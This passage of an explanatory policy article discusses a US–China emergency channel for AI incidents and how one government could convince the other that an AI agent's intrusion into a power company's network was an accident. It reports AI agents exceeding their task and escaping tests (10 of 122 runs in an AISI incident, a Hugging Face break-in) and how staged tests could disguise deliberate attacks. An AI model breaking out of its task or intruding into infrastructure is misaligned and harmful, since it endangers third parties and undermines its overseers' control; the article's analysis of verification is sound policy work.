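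One proposal is for China's foreign ministry to run the Chinese end of the channel with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which assesses AI models before release. The ministry has diplomats but lacks technical knowledge. The Cyberspace Administration has technical staff and easy access to the leadership, so it might run the Chinese end alone.

Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled on the maritime consultations. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, which the two governments would introduce in phases. Participants would agree on definitions, share information about risks and domestic rules, write the notification procedures and review past incidents. Unlike the emergency line, the dialogue would include military as well as civilian members. Existing defence channels would deal with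 military AI in the physical world, possibly including a mistake like the one about the cargo ship.

Of the two designs, only the review after an incident comes close to verification. A government would make a claim over the emergency line, and the technical subgroup could later ask what supported it. The designs therefore depend on each other, although officials would also start arguing in the subgroup about who was to blame.

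The actual arrangement differs from both. Bessent runs the Treasury and He Lifeng leads China's trade negotiations, and the AI talks have developed within the trade consultations. Neither foreign ministry is visibly in charge. The two men meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, which is an advantage. But the two countries quarrel most about tariffs, and the tariff truce their leaders extended in September runs only into January. Because the AI channel is part of the trade talks, a dispute over something like soybeans could interrupt it.

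The American technical side of the design has weakened too. Elmgren and Koh chose CAISI because it was the government's main contact with AI developers. Now that the most sensitive cyber testing is classified, a CAISI deputy on the line might not know what the NSA had found. An NSA deputy would be unlikely to reassure Beijing.

### When a government says it was an accident

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the control network of a power company in southern China, and Washington tells Beijing that the agent escaped from a test. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by The Straits Times, that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that no deliberate attack was under way.

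The two countries have faced a similar problem in an incident that did not involve AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had aimed at a Yugoslav arms agency and that intelligence officers had marked the agency in the wrong place on the map. The databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at an old address. In June a senior American diplomat, Thomas Pickering, flew to Beijing to explain this in detail, but Chinese officials found the explanation unconvincing. They could examine the bombed building, but the maps, the databases and the people who had chosen the target were all in America.

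In the power company's case, too, its own logs would show what the agent did, and American evaluators could help with much of the rest.

| What Washington says | What evaluators could offer | What Beijing would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| This company's agent did it | A transcript whose commands and times match the power company's logs | Very little, if the match is close |
| The agent does such things without orders | Repeated runs in a copy of the network, with Chinese observers in the room | That it is the same model with the same settings |
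| Nobody told it to attack | The agent's original instructions, with a hash from the day of the run | That the record is genuine and nobody staged the "test" |
| It has stopped | A list of commands to search for | That no second agent is still inside |
| The government did not know | Nothing | All of it |

The third row is the difficult one. Chinese investigators could test the transcript by withholding part of their logs and checking whether it matched those too. A company that had invented the agent's actions would probably fail. But a company hiding an order could hand over the true commands and change only the instructions at the top, and nothing in the power company's network would contradict them. A hash from the day of the run would expose that change, but it would not expose an innocent-looking test that an intelligence agency had written in advance, knowing that the agent was likely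 to stray from the task in a way useful to the agency.

Repeated runs have a related weakness. They can show that a model sometimes escapes by accident, but the same model can also attack on command, so they can't establish which happened in a given incident. They would still help. In AISI's own incident, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Chinese evaluators who had seen similar figures in a joint test would be less inclined to dismiss the American story as absurd, which is much like what the seismologists achieved.

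The timing of the call may be better evidence of whether the intrusion was an accident than anything in the laboratory. Once Beijing has found the agent, an honest government and an attacking one will both say it was an accident, so the claim is almost no evidence either way. A call made before Beijing has noticed is stronger evidence of an accident, because an attacker has little reason to reveal an intrusion that is working. Suppose an honest government would make that early call in 40 per cent of accidents, and an attacking government would make it in 5 per cent of attacks, as a cover story. The call is then eight times as likely after an accident as after an attack. Officials in Beijing who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance of an accident at 89 per cent. If they had been 90 per cent sure of an attack, they should now think the two about equally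 likely. These percentages are invented, but the argument does not depend on the exact values.

For one government to call the other early in an incident, the company involved must notice the problem quickly and be required to tell its government, and an official must have permission to make the call. Evaluators provide none of these conditions. After the call, they could help by telling a named Chinese counterpart within the hour which commands to search for.

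The US government would also have to be willing to help. In September it asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers for a few weeks, so it would probably not give Chinese observers in-person access to an unreleased one. If the agent instead ran on a Chinese open-weight model, American evaluators could rerun it the same afternoon without asking China, but they would still have to rely on China's account of who had given the instructions.

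Governments sometimes let such a matter drop without agreeing on what happened. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed. Two days later India said publicly that it had fired the missile by accident. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India refused, held its own, and dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan never got its proof, but nobody had died, no second missile came, and the crisis faded. After the deadly bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the United States paid compensation and the CIA dismissed an officer. By November 1999 the United States and China had signed the trade deal that opened the way for China to join the World Trade Organization, though they still disagreed about why the bombs had hit the embassy.

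Bessent has already taken a position that would help a little. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, when asked about the Hugging Face break-in, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible, not "a swarm of agents". By that standard, an American company would owe the Chinese power company an explanation and probably money, even if everyone accepted that the break-in there was an accident. Beijing could accept both without saying whether it believed the break-in was accidental.
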